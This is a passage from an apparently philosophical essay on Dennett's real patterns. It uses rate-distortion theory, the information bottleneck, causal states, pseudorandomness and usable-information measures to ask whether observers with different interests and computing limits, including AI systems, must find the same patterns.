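The doctor can use both groupings, since both summarize facts about the same patients. The groupings conflict only if we assume that the best theory lists the things that really exist and that there can be only one correct list. Danks's argument gives people who hold these views a reason to give up one of them. He mentions that they could keep both assumptions by combining all our goals into a single weighted standard for judging theories. But he knows of no concrete proposal for this, and it isn't clear to him what could justify one set of weights over another.

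In practice, people sometimes have to settle on one classification. Ludwig (2015) argues in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal* that statements about species, intelligence or obesity are true or false relative to a choice of ontology, and that this choice often depends on values. Two biologists who agree about every individual bird may count different numbers of species, and both may be right by their own definitions. If a law protects every species, they will still have to argue about which definition the law should use.

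### Two interpretations of Ella

Brown and Jones both want to predict what Ella will do, so different aims can't explain why they interpret her differently. Dennett argues that if she kills herself, as only Brown expects, Jones is as entitled to dismiss his failed prediction as noise as Brown is to dismiss a wrong guess about whether she will order steak or lobster. An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for instance if its defender has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets in the gun for foil-wrapped chocolates.

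Invented numbers can illustrate a tie between two schemes that need no such excuses. Suppose Brown and Jones each make 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree and are right 80 times, agree and are wrong 6 times, and disagree 14 times. Each is right in 7 of the disagreements, so each is right 87 times in total. Nothing indicates who will be right in a given disagreement.

A third person who knew both schemes couldn't be right more than 87 times either, but would still have the advantage of knowing which predictions to trust. Predictions are right 93 percent of the time when the schemes agree and half the time when they don't. In terms of entropy, Jones needs about 0.56 bits per prediction to record where he went wrong, while someone who uses both schemes needs about 0.45. Over a long record, this would save more bits than it takes to describe the second scheme.

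This doesn't make either scheme the true account of Ella's beliefs, so Dennett can still say that both patterns are real. But an observer has to choose between the schemes only if it lacks the memory to keep both. If it kept both and they conflicted on whether Ella was in danger, it would have a good reason to check on her.

The philosopher Donald Davidson took a milder view of rival interpretations. W. V. Quine had argued that two manuals for translating a language could differ even though no fact made one correct and the other wrong. Davidson compared such manuals to temperature scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Either reading can be converted into the other using F = 1.8C + 32, so using different scales gives people no reason to bet differently on the weather.

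Dennett rejects Davidson's comparison because it fits only rival descriptions that people can translate into each other without changing any prediction. Brown and Jones make different predictions about Ella, and no conversion could turn a prediction that she will kill herself into a prediction that she won't.

Dennett took this possibility less seriously in *True Believers*, calling radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions both make sense of it. The comparison applies less well to Ella's interpreters, who agree about most of her beliefs and differ only over the rest. But it suggests that the more evidence two observers share about a person, the less their interpretations can differ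 overall.

### Frames of reference for agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) also discuss the thermostat and the lectern in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can say whether a system has agency, the capacity to steer events toward a goal, without first choosing a frame of reference. Working in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to make decisions by pursuing rewards, they take a common definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each condition depends on a prior choice.

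- **Boundary.** An agent must be separate from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity.
- **Source of action.** An agent must originate what it does, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeler includes.
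- **Goal.** Any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- **Adaptation.** An agent must adjust to what happens to it. A program that always responds to the same input in the same way adapts if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule itself.

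The third condition has a mathematical counterpart. Researchers sometimes try to infer from a system's behavior what reward it is pursuing. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior, because no action is then better than any other. To rule this answer out, they have to add a principle of their own, such as a preference for simple explanations.

Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples require. Calling the broken thermostat goal-directed adds nothing to knowing that its output never changes, so the description fails for the same reason it does for the lectern. If we know a working thermostat's goal, we can predict how it will respond to an open window. Frames therefore differ in how much they help an observer predict, and Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible principle for choosing among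 them. They say their argument is purely philosophical so far, with no mathematical definition of a frame and no proof. Without a definition, we can't tell whether there is a rule for converting between frames, as there is for temperature scales. But two people who state their frames can still agree that a thermostat is an agent in one frame and not in the other.

### Strange words and alien languages

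An observer might also sort the world into categories that no person would choose. In *Dividing Reality*, Hirsch (1993) asks why it seems reasonable for our words to divide up the world as they do, which he calls the division problem. His strange word "gricular" applies to anything that is either green or circular. A language that used such words instead of ours could be just as able to state facts. Suppose it also has a word for things that are either green or not circular. Anything to which both words apply must be green, so its speakers can report that grass is green without a word for "green".

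One practical reason to avoid strange words is that they can endanger an observer who generalizes from a few examples. Someone who has safely eaten a few circular green leaves, and who thinks in terms of "gricular", might go on to try a circular red one, which could be fatal if color indicates which leaves are safe. An observer who already had complete information about leaves could use either vocabulary safely. Hirsch criticizes several answers, including practical ones like this and the idea that language must reflect objective natural kinds, and concludes that the problem is not easily solved.

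Sider, a realist about structure, holds in *Writing the Book of the World* that a fundamental theory represents the world as having a structure that corresponds to its basic terms. A theory with strange basic terms could therefore misdescribe the world even if every sentence in it were true. This may be a good reason to reject "gricular" in fundamental physics, but "green" doesn't belong there either. For everyday categories, the compression test shows only that speakers of the strange language need longer sentences to describe regularities that depend on color. They can fix that by introducing a short word for green, and they will have a reason to do so if they care about those regularities.

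Words like "gricular" still describe familiar things and their properties, but the philosopher Matti Eklund is interested in languages that differ more deeply from ours. In a review of Eklund's *Alien Structure*, Mahant (2025) recounts the book's opening story, in which an explorer meets a scientifically advanced community whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. After learning our language, the aliens find it incredible that reality could contain what our sentences need in order to be true.

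In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) calls one language alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of expression, or additional ways of combining them, that differ in the kind of meaning they have. Unusual grammar alone is not enough. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund gives the example of a language invented by the writer Jorge Luis Borges, in which "the moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". He considers even this fairly familiar, because it is built around verbs. His main reason for thinking that alien languages are possible is that it would be a miracle if human beings already had every kind of meaning.

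Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that we could borrow whatever we lack. If angels use "flurg" for something we can't express, we can introduce a word that refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund objects that we would not then be representing the thing in the way the angels do. Richardson answers that we could also stipulate that our word shares the relevant structure of theirs. He admits this might be impossible in practice and argues only that nothing rules it out in principle.

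Richardson thinks the real barrier is understanding. We might know that a sentence means whatever the angels mean by it and still be unable to think the thought, because our minds lack the necessary abilities. The same applies to patterns. Someone who has borrowed the word "flurg" can talk about flurgs but can't predict where the next one will appear without asking an angel.

### From possible observers to actual ones

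These stories show that an observer could predict people without using beliefs, that two interpretations could tie, and that a language could state every fact we can in terms we would find absurd. Their inventors stipulate these results, so the stories are not evidence of how common such observers are. Dennett, for example, stipulates that the Martians can follow every particle, and he sets quantum indeterminacy aside as a minor complication. Any real observer, including a powerful AI system, has limited time, memory and data, and so needs shortcuts. The Martian example doesn't show whether an AI system's shortcuts would resemble ours.

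Philosophers who apply these ideas to AI are similarly cautious. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund describes AI systems as language users that are at least potentially very different from people. *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics*, which asks how we could recognize non-human meanings in AI systems, is openly exploratory and aims largely to persuade readers that such meanings are possible. Such meanings might be hard to detect. Mahant points out that if very different sentences can express the same content, beings who speak perfect English might express contents quite unlike ours.

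Which observers exist depends on what their surroundings allow and reward. Abrams (2023), in *Random Foraging and Perceived Randomness*, illustrates this with a simulation that uses Wimsatt's idea of perceived randomness. Something is perceptually random for an organism if the organism can't predict it, whether or not it is physically random. In an enormous garden, plants grow in a perfectly regular pattern of diamonds within diamonds. Insects that can detect a plant only from very close by have evolved to find food by walking due north, south, east or west. Then a gardener begins to rotate the whole pattern a little each year. The garden is as orderly as before, but the insects find food at very few of the pattern's angles.

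An observer that could see the whole garden could easily find the plants, but the possibility of such an observer doesn't help the insects. If the garden turns slowly enough, natural selection can adjust the directions in which they walk. If it turns too fast, the population dies out, even though a later rotation would have brought the plants back into the insects' path.

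## How accepted error and chosen relevance fix the pattern

Vervet monkeys have three alarm calls, one each for leopards, eagles and snakes. A choice among three calls can carry at most about 1.6 bits, which is far too little to describe all the ways a predator might approach, so each call leaves out most of the scene. In *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, the philosopher Manolo Martínez uses these calls to introduce rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with inexact copies. Dennett discussed the trade-off between error and length of description only in general terms, but this theory lets us calculate how short a description can be for an observer who accepts a given amount of error.

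The calculation starts from a distortion measure, a numerical score for how bad it is to replace the original data with an inexact copy. For a row of dots, the simplest measure gives 0 to a dot that the copy gets right and 1 to a dot that it gets wrong, so the average distortion is the fraction of wrong dots. The rate is the number of bits per symbol that the description uses. The rate-distortion function, R(D), is the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below a limit D. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved that

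R(D) = min I(X;X̂),

where X is the original symbol, X̂ is the copy, and the minimum covers every way of making copies whose expected distortion is at most D. The quantity I(X;X̂) is the mutual information between the two, the average number of bits by which seeing the copy reduces our uncertainty about the original.

The function has a simple form for a source that produces independent zeros and ones, with a probability p of producing a 1, if each wrong symbol counts as one error:

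R(D) = h(p) − h(D), as long as D is below both p and 1 − p.

Here h is the binary entropy, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). An exact copy takes h(p) bits per symbol. An observer who accepts a fraction D of errors doesn't need to know where they are, which would take up to h(D) bits per symbol. Once D reaches the smaller of p and 1 − p, the observer needs no message, because writing the more common symbol every time is accurate enough.

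### Counting the bits in Dennett's frames

Dennett gave the length of the bit map, 900 bits, but did not calculate the lengths of the shorter messages. We can do so if we assume that the noise flips each dot independently with probability p. The exceptions to bar code can then be written as a string of 900 zeros and ones, in which a 1 marks a flipped dot, and encoding that string takes 900 × h(p) bits on average. The figures below leave out the few bits that describe bar code itself.

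| Noise | Bits to list every exception | Bits if 10 percent of dots may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 0 |
| 10% | 422 | 0 |
| 25% | 730 | 308 |
| 33% | 823 | 401 |
| 50% | 900 | 478 |

The figure for 1 percent noise can be checked by hand. Specifying one position among 900 takes about 9.8 bits, so nine positions take about 88. But the order of the list doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves about 18 bits. That leaves about 70 bits, plus a few to encode the number of exceptions.

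Even the frame of pure noise needs only 478 bits if a tenth of the dots may be wrong, which is the difficulty Dennett's test ran into once it allowed inexact copies. The solution is to compare descriptions at the same level of accuracy. Someone who knew nothing about bar code would need 478 bits to copy any of these frames with 10 percent errors. In the frame with 25 percent noise, bar code reduces this to 308 bits, a saving of 170. The saving is the same for every error tolerance from zero to 25 percent and then shrinks. In the frame with 50 percent noise, bar code saves nothing at any tolerance. So on this version of the test, whether bar code is real in a frame doesn't depend on the observer's tolerance, unless the observer would accept random guesses.

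The formula also implies that an observer saves log₂((1 − D)/D) bits by accepting one more wrong dot. The saving is about 6.6 bits for an observer who already accepts 1 percent errors, but only 1.6 bits at 25 percent.

Counting wrong dots does not suit an observer who cares how much noise there is but not where it falls, as Dennett did with his misspelled sentence. Suppose this observer receives a new version of frame A, made by flipping a fresh 25 percent of the dots in a clean print of bar code. On average, the new version will differ from frame A in 37.5 percent of its dots, while the clean print would differ in only 25 percent. The clean print therefore scores better, although this observer would prefer the noisy version. They need a different distortion measure, such as the difference between the two frames' noise levels, and by that measure a message of a few bits is enough. An observer's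 interests determine the measure, and its noise tolerance is the highest average distortion it will accept.

### Where Jones's pattern becomes the shorter one

Jones uses bar code and expects to be wrong a third of the time, while Brown uses a longer rule that is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Suppose they describe a frame of 900 dots, Jones gets 33 percent of them wrong, and Brown's rule takes 200 more bits to state. Each can add corrections until the description is as accurate as an observer requires. The lengths below are in bits and leave out the part that both descriptions share.

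| Errors the observer accepts | Jones's description | Brown's description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 823 | 458 |
| 5% | 566 | 200 |
| 10% | 401 | 200 |
| 15% | 275 | 200 |
| 20% | 174 | 200 |
| 25% | 93 | 200 |
| 33% | 0 | 200 |

The two lengths are equal when 900 × (h(0.33) − h(D)) = 200, which happens at a tolerance of about 18.6 percent. Brown's description is shorter for anyone who accepts fewer errors than that, and Jones's is shorter for anyone who accepts more. The crossover is approximate because Shannon's theorem gives a limit that codes approach as the data get longer, so real codes for 900 dots would need slightly more bits. Jones's pattern saves 77 bits at every tolerance below 33 percent, so it remains real on both sides of the crossover. Crossing 18.6 percent changes only which of the two real patterns gives the shorter description.

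The crossover also depends on how much data the observer has, because Brown states the rule only once but it prevents errors throughout the record. In a record of fewer than about 318 dots, the rule would never save as many bits as the 200 needed to state it, even for an observer who wanted a perfect copy. In a record of 9,000 dots, it would save more than 200 bits for anyone who accepted an error rate below about 31 percent. An AI system that has seen ten times as much data as a person can therefore have good reason to use a more complicated pattern, even if both have the same interests and tolerance for error.

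### Relevance to another variable

The right distortion measure is often hard to specify. For example, nobody knows exactly which features of a sound wave people use to understand speech, so nobody can write down a score for how badly a compressed recording distorts them. Rate-distortion theory requires that score at the outset, and Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) point out in *The information bottleneck method* that choosing the measure arbitrarily also makes the choice of features arbitrary.

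They replace the score with a second variable, Y, that the observer wants to know about. If Y is the transcript of a recording, the relevant features are those that help to identify the words. If Y is the speaker's identity, other features of the same recording become relevant. The information bottleneck is a method for compressing the original data, X, into a summary, Z, that keeps as much information about Y as possible. It does this by minimizing

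I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the data, and I(Z;Y) is the number of bits it provides about Y. The number β is how many bits of description the observer will accept to gain one bit about Y. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* explains that only compression matters as β approaches zero, and that prediction matters most as β grows without limit. At β = 0, the best summary puts everything in a single group.

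Tishby and colleagues proved that the best summary satisfies

p(z|x) = p(z) × exp(−β × KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]) / N(x).

The left side is the probability of assigning item x to group z. N(x) makes these probabilities add up to 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information someone loses by using the group's probabilities for Y in place of the item's own. An item therefore tends to join large groups and groups whose predictions resemble its own, and the second tendency gets stronger as β increases. The divergence serves as a distortion measure, but it follows mathematically once someone has chosen Y.

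The equation doesn't give the answer directly, because a group's predictions depend on which items belong to it. Tishby and colleagues call such equations self-consistent. To solve them, they start with a rough grouping, work out what each group predicts, reassign the items, and repeat until the groups settle. They proved that this process converges, but not that it always ends with the same grouping. Two observers with the same data and the same Y could start from different groupings and finish with different ones.

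### One set of berries, several groupings

An example shows how much depends on Y. Suppose four kinds of berry are equally common, and people have recorded how often each kind makes an eater ill and how often its juice permanently stains cloth.

| Berry | Chance of illness | Chance of a permanent stain |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 95% | 95% |
| Black | 75% | 25% |
| Blue | 25% | 75% |
| White | 5% | 5% |

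Someone who wants to eat the berries and can remember only two groups of equal size should put red with black and blue with white. Knowing a berry's group then provides 0.39 bits of information about whether it will make the eater ill, compared with 0.45 bits from knowing its exact kind. A dyer should put red with blue and black with white. The eater's grouping would be almost useless to the dyer, because it provides only 0.03 bits about stains. The two people group the same berries differently, and neither is mistaken.

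A third person might care equally about illness and stains. If the two are independent within each kind of berry, and this person can use at most one bit, there are two equally good ways to group the berries: red against all the others, or white against all the others. Both differ from the eater's grouping and the dyer's. An observer with wider interests may therefore have to draw new boundaries instead of subdividing the categories of observers with narrower interests.

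The groups also depend on β. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each kind of berry must belong wholly to one group. For the eater, a single group is best until β reaches about 2.6. Splitting the berries into the two pairs is then best until β reaches about 16, after which it is best to separate all four kinds. In the original method, where an item can belong partly to several groups, the first split comes at a β below 2. Tishby and colleagues found that groups split at critical values of β, which produces a hierarchy of finer and finer categories.

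Raising β step by step can miss good groupings. Suppose the eater's memory holds only 0.9 bits per berry on average, which is too little for two equal groups. The best grouping available is then red against everything else, which takes 0.81 bits because most berries belong to the larger group and a good code gives that group a shorter name. But no value of β selects this grouping for the eater. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a team that avoided the problem by keeping compression and relevance as separate goals. The team found many optimal groupings that the usual procedure cannot find, in tasks ranging from compressing the English alphabet to classifying colors in natural images.

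### Groupings that predict the whole future

The eater and the dyer each chose one fact to predict. An observer could instead try to predict everything a process will do next, which is the aim of *Computational Mechanics*, by the physicists Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield. They credit Dennett with making predictors that tolerate error central to an account of what patterns are, but object that his account lacks mathematical detail and concerns a single configuration of dots. Noise involves probabilities, and they think the natural setting for probabilities is an ensemble, the whole range of sequences a process could produce.

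Shalizi and Crutchfield group the possible pasts of a process into causal states. Two pasts belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. An observer who knows the current causal state can forget the rest of the past, because remembering it would not improve any prediction. The memory needed to store the current state, in bits, is the entropy of the causal states, which they call statistical complexity.

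For example, suppose one row of bar code continued forever, with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. Only the current position in the 20-dot cycle matters for predicting the rest, so there are 20 causal states, and remembering the current one takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Independent noise at 1, 10, 25 or 33 percent doesn't change these states, because someone who has seen a long enough past can still work out the position. But noise weakens the pattern. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure a pattern's strength by how much it reduces uncertainty per symbol, which here falls from about 0.92 bits per dot at 1 percent noise to 0.09 at 33 percent. At 50 percent, every past gives the same predictions, so there is only one causal state, and remembering it takes 0 bits.

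For an observer who predicts in this way, "bar code with 25 percent noise" completely describes how the dots behave. Such an observer accepts any differences between samples but no errors in the probabilities.

The most important result on whether observers must agree is a proof that the causal states are unique. Among groupings that predict the future as well as the past allows, they require the least memory, and any other grouping that does equally well on both counts differs from them only with probability zero. The proof assumes that the process produces distinct symbols at regular intervals and that its statistics do not change over time. Two observers of such a process who both wanted the best predictions from the least memory would therefore arrive at the same categories, however much they differed in other ways.

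Shalizi saw that this might conflict with Quine's argument that rival interpretations can be equally good. In his Bactra Review article on Dennett's *Brainchildren*, he joked that Quine was "saved for another day" because nobody had yet proved uniqueness. He later added a note that a proof now existed, but declined to say what it meant for Quine or Dennett.

It leaves Dennett better off than the joke suggests. An observer who combined Brown's and Jones's schemes would know more about Ella than either man, so the theorem applies to neither scheme alone. If Ella's behavior meets the assumptions, the theorem implies that there is one most economical way to make the best predictions about her, but not that this way involves beliefs. Observers who settle for less than the best predictions can still divide up the same past differently. In the bottleneck, if X is the past and Y is the whole future,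 the groups approach the causal states as β grows without limit, while lower values of β allow coarser categories.

### Pattern and noise in a single frame

Dennett's frames are single objects, and people often want to know what pattern a single object has without considering what else might have been produced in its place. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to do this in the 1970s. His structure function takes a string x and a limit of α bits. Its value is based on the smallest finite set of strings that contains x and that a program of at most α bits can list. The value is the number of bits needed to pick out one member of that set.

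The program describes the regularities of x, and picking x out of the set supplies the rest. If the program can use only a few bits, the best set for frame D is every possible frame of 900 dots, and picking out the right one takes 900 bits. With enough bits to describe bar code and the number of exceptions, the set shrinks to the frames that differ from bar code in nine places. Picking out D then takes only about 70 bits, and this steep drop marks the pattern. If the exceptions really are random, what remains is noise, and each bit added to the program saves only one bit in picking out the frame, because the program can only list exceptions.

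Applied to Jones and Brown's frame, the function supports Brown's complaint. The 200 extra bits reduce the remainder from about 823 bits to 258, so they describe pattern, not noise. This result doesn't require anyone to choose a tolerance. But the two parts together reproduce the frame exactly, so the result applies to an observer who tolerates no error. Jones can accept it and still prefer bar code, because he never wanted an exact copy.

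The structure function has a more awkward consequence for Dennett's actual frames, because a short program generated their pseudorandom noise. Once the budget covers that program, the smallest set contains only the frame itself, the remainder falls to zero, and all the noise counts as pattern, even in frame F.

No program can calculate the structure function in general, since it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. *Computational Mechanics* raises the same objection to a similar measure called sophistication, which is meant to separate the regular part of a program from the random data it uses.

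### Whether bends in the curve mark shared patterns

Brown's rule, without any corrections, gives the shortest description for every tolerance from 5 percent to 18.6 percent, so it is no accident when observers with different tolerances in that range agree on the pattern. Below 5 percent, the description suddenly gets longer, because correcting the first error adds about 4.2 bits. The curve of length against tolerance therefore bends sharply at 5 percent.

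Observers who differ in how much they dislike errors can choose the same description at a bend of this kind. Suppose that each observer has a limit on how many bits they will add to a description to remove one wrong dot. Brown's rule reduces the number of errors from 297 to 45 by adding 200 bits, so it is worthwhile for any observer whose limit is above about 0.8 bits per error. Correcting the remaining errors is worthwhile only for observers whose limit is above 4.2 bits. All observers with limits between these values will use the same description, although one may dislike errors five times as much as another.

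The curve for a fair coin has no such bend. If an observer weights each error as equal to one bit, the best compromise accepts errors on a third of the tosses. At two bits per error it accepts them on a fifth, and at three bits on a ninth. Each compromise is best at only one weighting, so observers who weight errors differently have no reason to agree.

Martínez contrasts the coin with a model of two natural kinds, such as two predators. Each kind has a main property, present half the time, and four others that each match it 95 percent of the time. The ten properties can occur in 1,024 combinations, yet the curve bends sharply at a rate of 2 bits, which Martínez calls a sweet spot. The best code at that rate uses one bit per kind to record whether most of its five properties are present. The receiver then assumes all five are present if the answer is yes and absent if it is no. The two bits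 reduce the average error from 50 percent to about 4 percent. Removing the last 4 percent would take another 2.3 bits.

The receiver in this model reconstructs a perfect example of each kind, much as someone who hears the word "bird" pictures a typical bird. In *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, Martínez argues that familiar ways of categorizing things, including by prototype, emerge from the trade-off between faithfulness and the amount of information transmitted. The bend is also fairly robust, and would remain at 2 bits if the properties copied the main one with 96 percent reliability instead of 95.

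But whether the curve bends depends on the distortion measure as well as on the world. Martínez's model counts errors in all ten properties equally. An observer who cared about only one of them would get the same curve as for a coin toss, which has no bend. A bend is therefore evidence that observers with different tolerances will share a pattern if they already agree on which errors matter, but it can't show that observers with different interests will.

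The model does suggest how agreement could extend further. Suppose an observer who cares about a single copied property receives only the bit for the kind. That bit still predicts each copied property in the group correctly about 95 percent of the time. The category therefore serves every observer who cares about one of these properties well, though it isn't exactly what any of them would have designed. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, defends the similar view that natural kinds are categories that suit our aims and also those of a wide range of alternative agents. On this view, natural kinds are fairly objective but not completely independent of observers' standpoints.

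The berries have no equally good shared category. The eater's pairs are almost useless to the dyer, even though they remain the eater's best choice over a wide range of β. The number of categories that suit many interests therefore depends on how strongly the properties of things correlate, which researchers have to find out by observation.

Some bends are also artifacts of the method. The documentation for dit, a software package for information theory, warns against overinterpreting them when X determines Y completely, as it would if each kind of berry either always or never made people ill. Searching over values of β can then miss parts of the curve and return trivial solutions.

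### Choices that the calculation leaves to others

All of these results assume that someone has already chosen a distortion measure or a relevant variable. Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, concedes that if researchers could choose the measure freely, they could make any system look efficient. He therefore thinks they need an educated guess about an animal's biological goals before they can tell an efficient system from an inefficient one. In machine learning, engineers specify the measure themselves as a loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce.

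The difficulty affects comparisons between people and AI systems. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used ideas from rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck to compare human categories with those of language models. They had no outside variable to serve as Y, so they treated a category as good if its members were close together in the numerical codes a model uses for words. This measure is reasonable, but the researchers chose it, and a human category that looks inefficient by this measure may be an efficient summary for a purpose the measure leaves out.

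Choosing Y still leaves open how to score predictions of it. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that intuition seems to have motivated the original use of mutual information, and that researchers only later connected it with logarithmic loss, a specific way of scoring predictions. This score rewards accurate probabilities, whatever the observer plans to do with them. Suppose someone will eat a berry only if its chance of causing illness is below 10 percent. The eater's pairs put white berries, at 5 percent, with blue ones, at 25 percent, for an average of 15 percent. Using that average, this cautious person would refuse both, and would do better with a grouping that separates white from everything else. Both eaters want to predict illness, but they differ over which mistakes they can accept. Mutual information alone can't express that difference, but it can be expressed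 through rewards.

Tishby and colleagues also assume that the observer knows how often each combination of X and Y occurs. The berry eater would have to learn those frequencies from a limited number of meals, and a grouping that fits a small sample might work badly on the next bush.

These measures also leave out computation. Martínez explains that information theory treats the devices that encode and decode messages as black boxes. It sets limits on how much they can compress a signal, regardless of how they do it. He adds computational complexity as a third factor, alongside rate and distortion, because a slightly less accurate code may need much simpler machinery. Brown's rule is 200 bits long whether it takes a second or a year to apply, so the crossover at 18.6 percent does not account for the speed that could put Jones ahead in their bets.

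## How limits on computation decide what looks like structure

A pseudorandom number generator is a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. Dennett used one to add the noise to his frames, and he remarks in a footnote that anyone he sent its description to could produce exactly the same digits. Whether an observer can find that short description without his help depends on how much computing the observer can do.

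### Noise that follows a rule

A linear congruential generator, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after dividing by m:

next number = (a × last number + c) mod m.

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 7, the generator produces 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then repeats. The series looks haphazard, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after dividing by 4 cycle through 3, 2, 1, 0.

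Suppose Dennett's program used a larger generator of this kind and flipped a dot whenever the next number fell in the lower half of the range. That would flip about half the dots, as in frame F. An observer who knew the generator and the seed could work out which dots the program had flipped, flip them back, and see five perfect squares. The observer could then describe the frame using bar code, the generator and the seed, possibly in fewer than 900 bits. The description needs bar code because the generator supplies only the flips. Bar code is therefore a real pattern in frame F for this observer, even though everyone else sees no pattern there.

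An observer who knows the generator but not the seed can try every seed. A computer can test all 65,536 possible 16-bit seeds almost instantly, but no computer could test all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit seeds. The observer can ignore the possibility of a lucky match, because the chance that any of the 65,536 seeds would reproduce 900 genuinely random dots is one in 2⁸⁸⁴.

Neural networks can learn to predict some generators without being told the rule. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on series from linear congruential generators. They tested them on series whose values of a and c had not appeared in training. For m = 2,048, a network with a single layer could predict the series, and its accuracy rose in jumps after it had seen 2, 4, 8, 16 and more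 numbers. When m is a power of two, the last binary digit of the numbers repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four steps, and so on. The network had learned to copy these digits from earlier in the series. An observer with a short record can therefore predict the last few digits while the others still look random, and can predict more of them with a longer record.

The closest test to frame F is in Tao and Barkeshli's *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025). They showed networks only the first binary digit of each number, which is all that the flips would reveal in the imagined version of Dennett's program. With m = 65,536, a trained network predicted the 256th digit with 95 percent accuracy. A frame has 900 dots, and the network takes far more than 900 bits to describe, so it would not shorten the description of one frame. Like Brown's rule, it would save bits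 only over a large amount of data.

Harder generators scramble each number before printing it. For one such family, Tao and Barkeshli found that a network needed about √m/2 numbers before it could predict the next one reliably. The default generator in NumPy, a popular software library for scientific computing, belongs to the same family and has m = 2¹²⁸. If the trend continued that far, a network would need about nine billion billion numbers.

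### Noise that no efficient observer can predict

Cryptographers try to design generators whose output looks random to every efficient observer, even one that knows how the generator works. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition. A generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. It is secure if no polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, can tell the output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Equivalently, no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. One generator in practical use encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

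Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography relies on the assumption that there are. If that assumption is correct, some generators produce output in which neither people nor much more capable AI systems could find a pattern. With a long enough seed, even a system a million times faster than any existing machine could not distinguish the output from coin tosses unless it obtained the seed.

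Adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this. The shortest program for the output contains the generator and the seed, and it runs quickly, so the output would still count as highly compressible. Working backward from the output to the seed is the slow part. A measure of what an observer can find therefore has to be based on how well the observer can predict the data without being given the seed.

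### Information that a limited observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of this kind. Its example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's theory, the messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Someone without the key or that power learns almost nothing from them.

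Xu and colleagues begin with the set of predictors that an observer is able to use, which they call V. It could contain all linear formulas, for example, or all neural networks of a certain design. They write H_V(Y|X) for the fewest bits, on average, that any predictor in the set needs to encode Y after seeing X, and H_V(Y) for the fewest it needs without seeing X. The V-information that X provides about Y is the difference:

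I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as an observer-relative generalization of Shannon's measure. The paper also notes that its value for a single case can be negative, when a predictor would have done better to ignore X.

A staircase light with two switches illustrates the definition. The light is on when one switch is up and the other is down, and each switch is equally likely to be in either position. An observer who can only score each switch separately and add the scores gets 0 bits of information about the light, because neither switch reveals anything by itself. If a single reading of whether the switches match replaces the two separate readings, the same observer gets 1 bit.

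The data processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation performed on X can increase its mutual information with Y. But Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating any. This wording suits Dennett's view better, because he holds that the pattern was there before anyone did the calculation.

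V-information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how much it must know to do so. Two observers might predict equally well, one using a short rule and the other a large body of theory. Finzi and colleagues also object that V restricts only the time needed to use a predictor, while finding a good one may take far longer.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues measure what an observer has to know separately from what it still can't predict. They consider all the programs that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and generate samples, within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the program P that minimizes

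|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using the program's probabilities. For the best program, they call the first term the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), and the second its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. Their sum resembles Gładziejewski's total of a rule and its corrections, with a time limit added.

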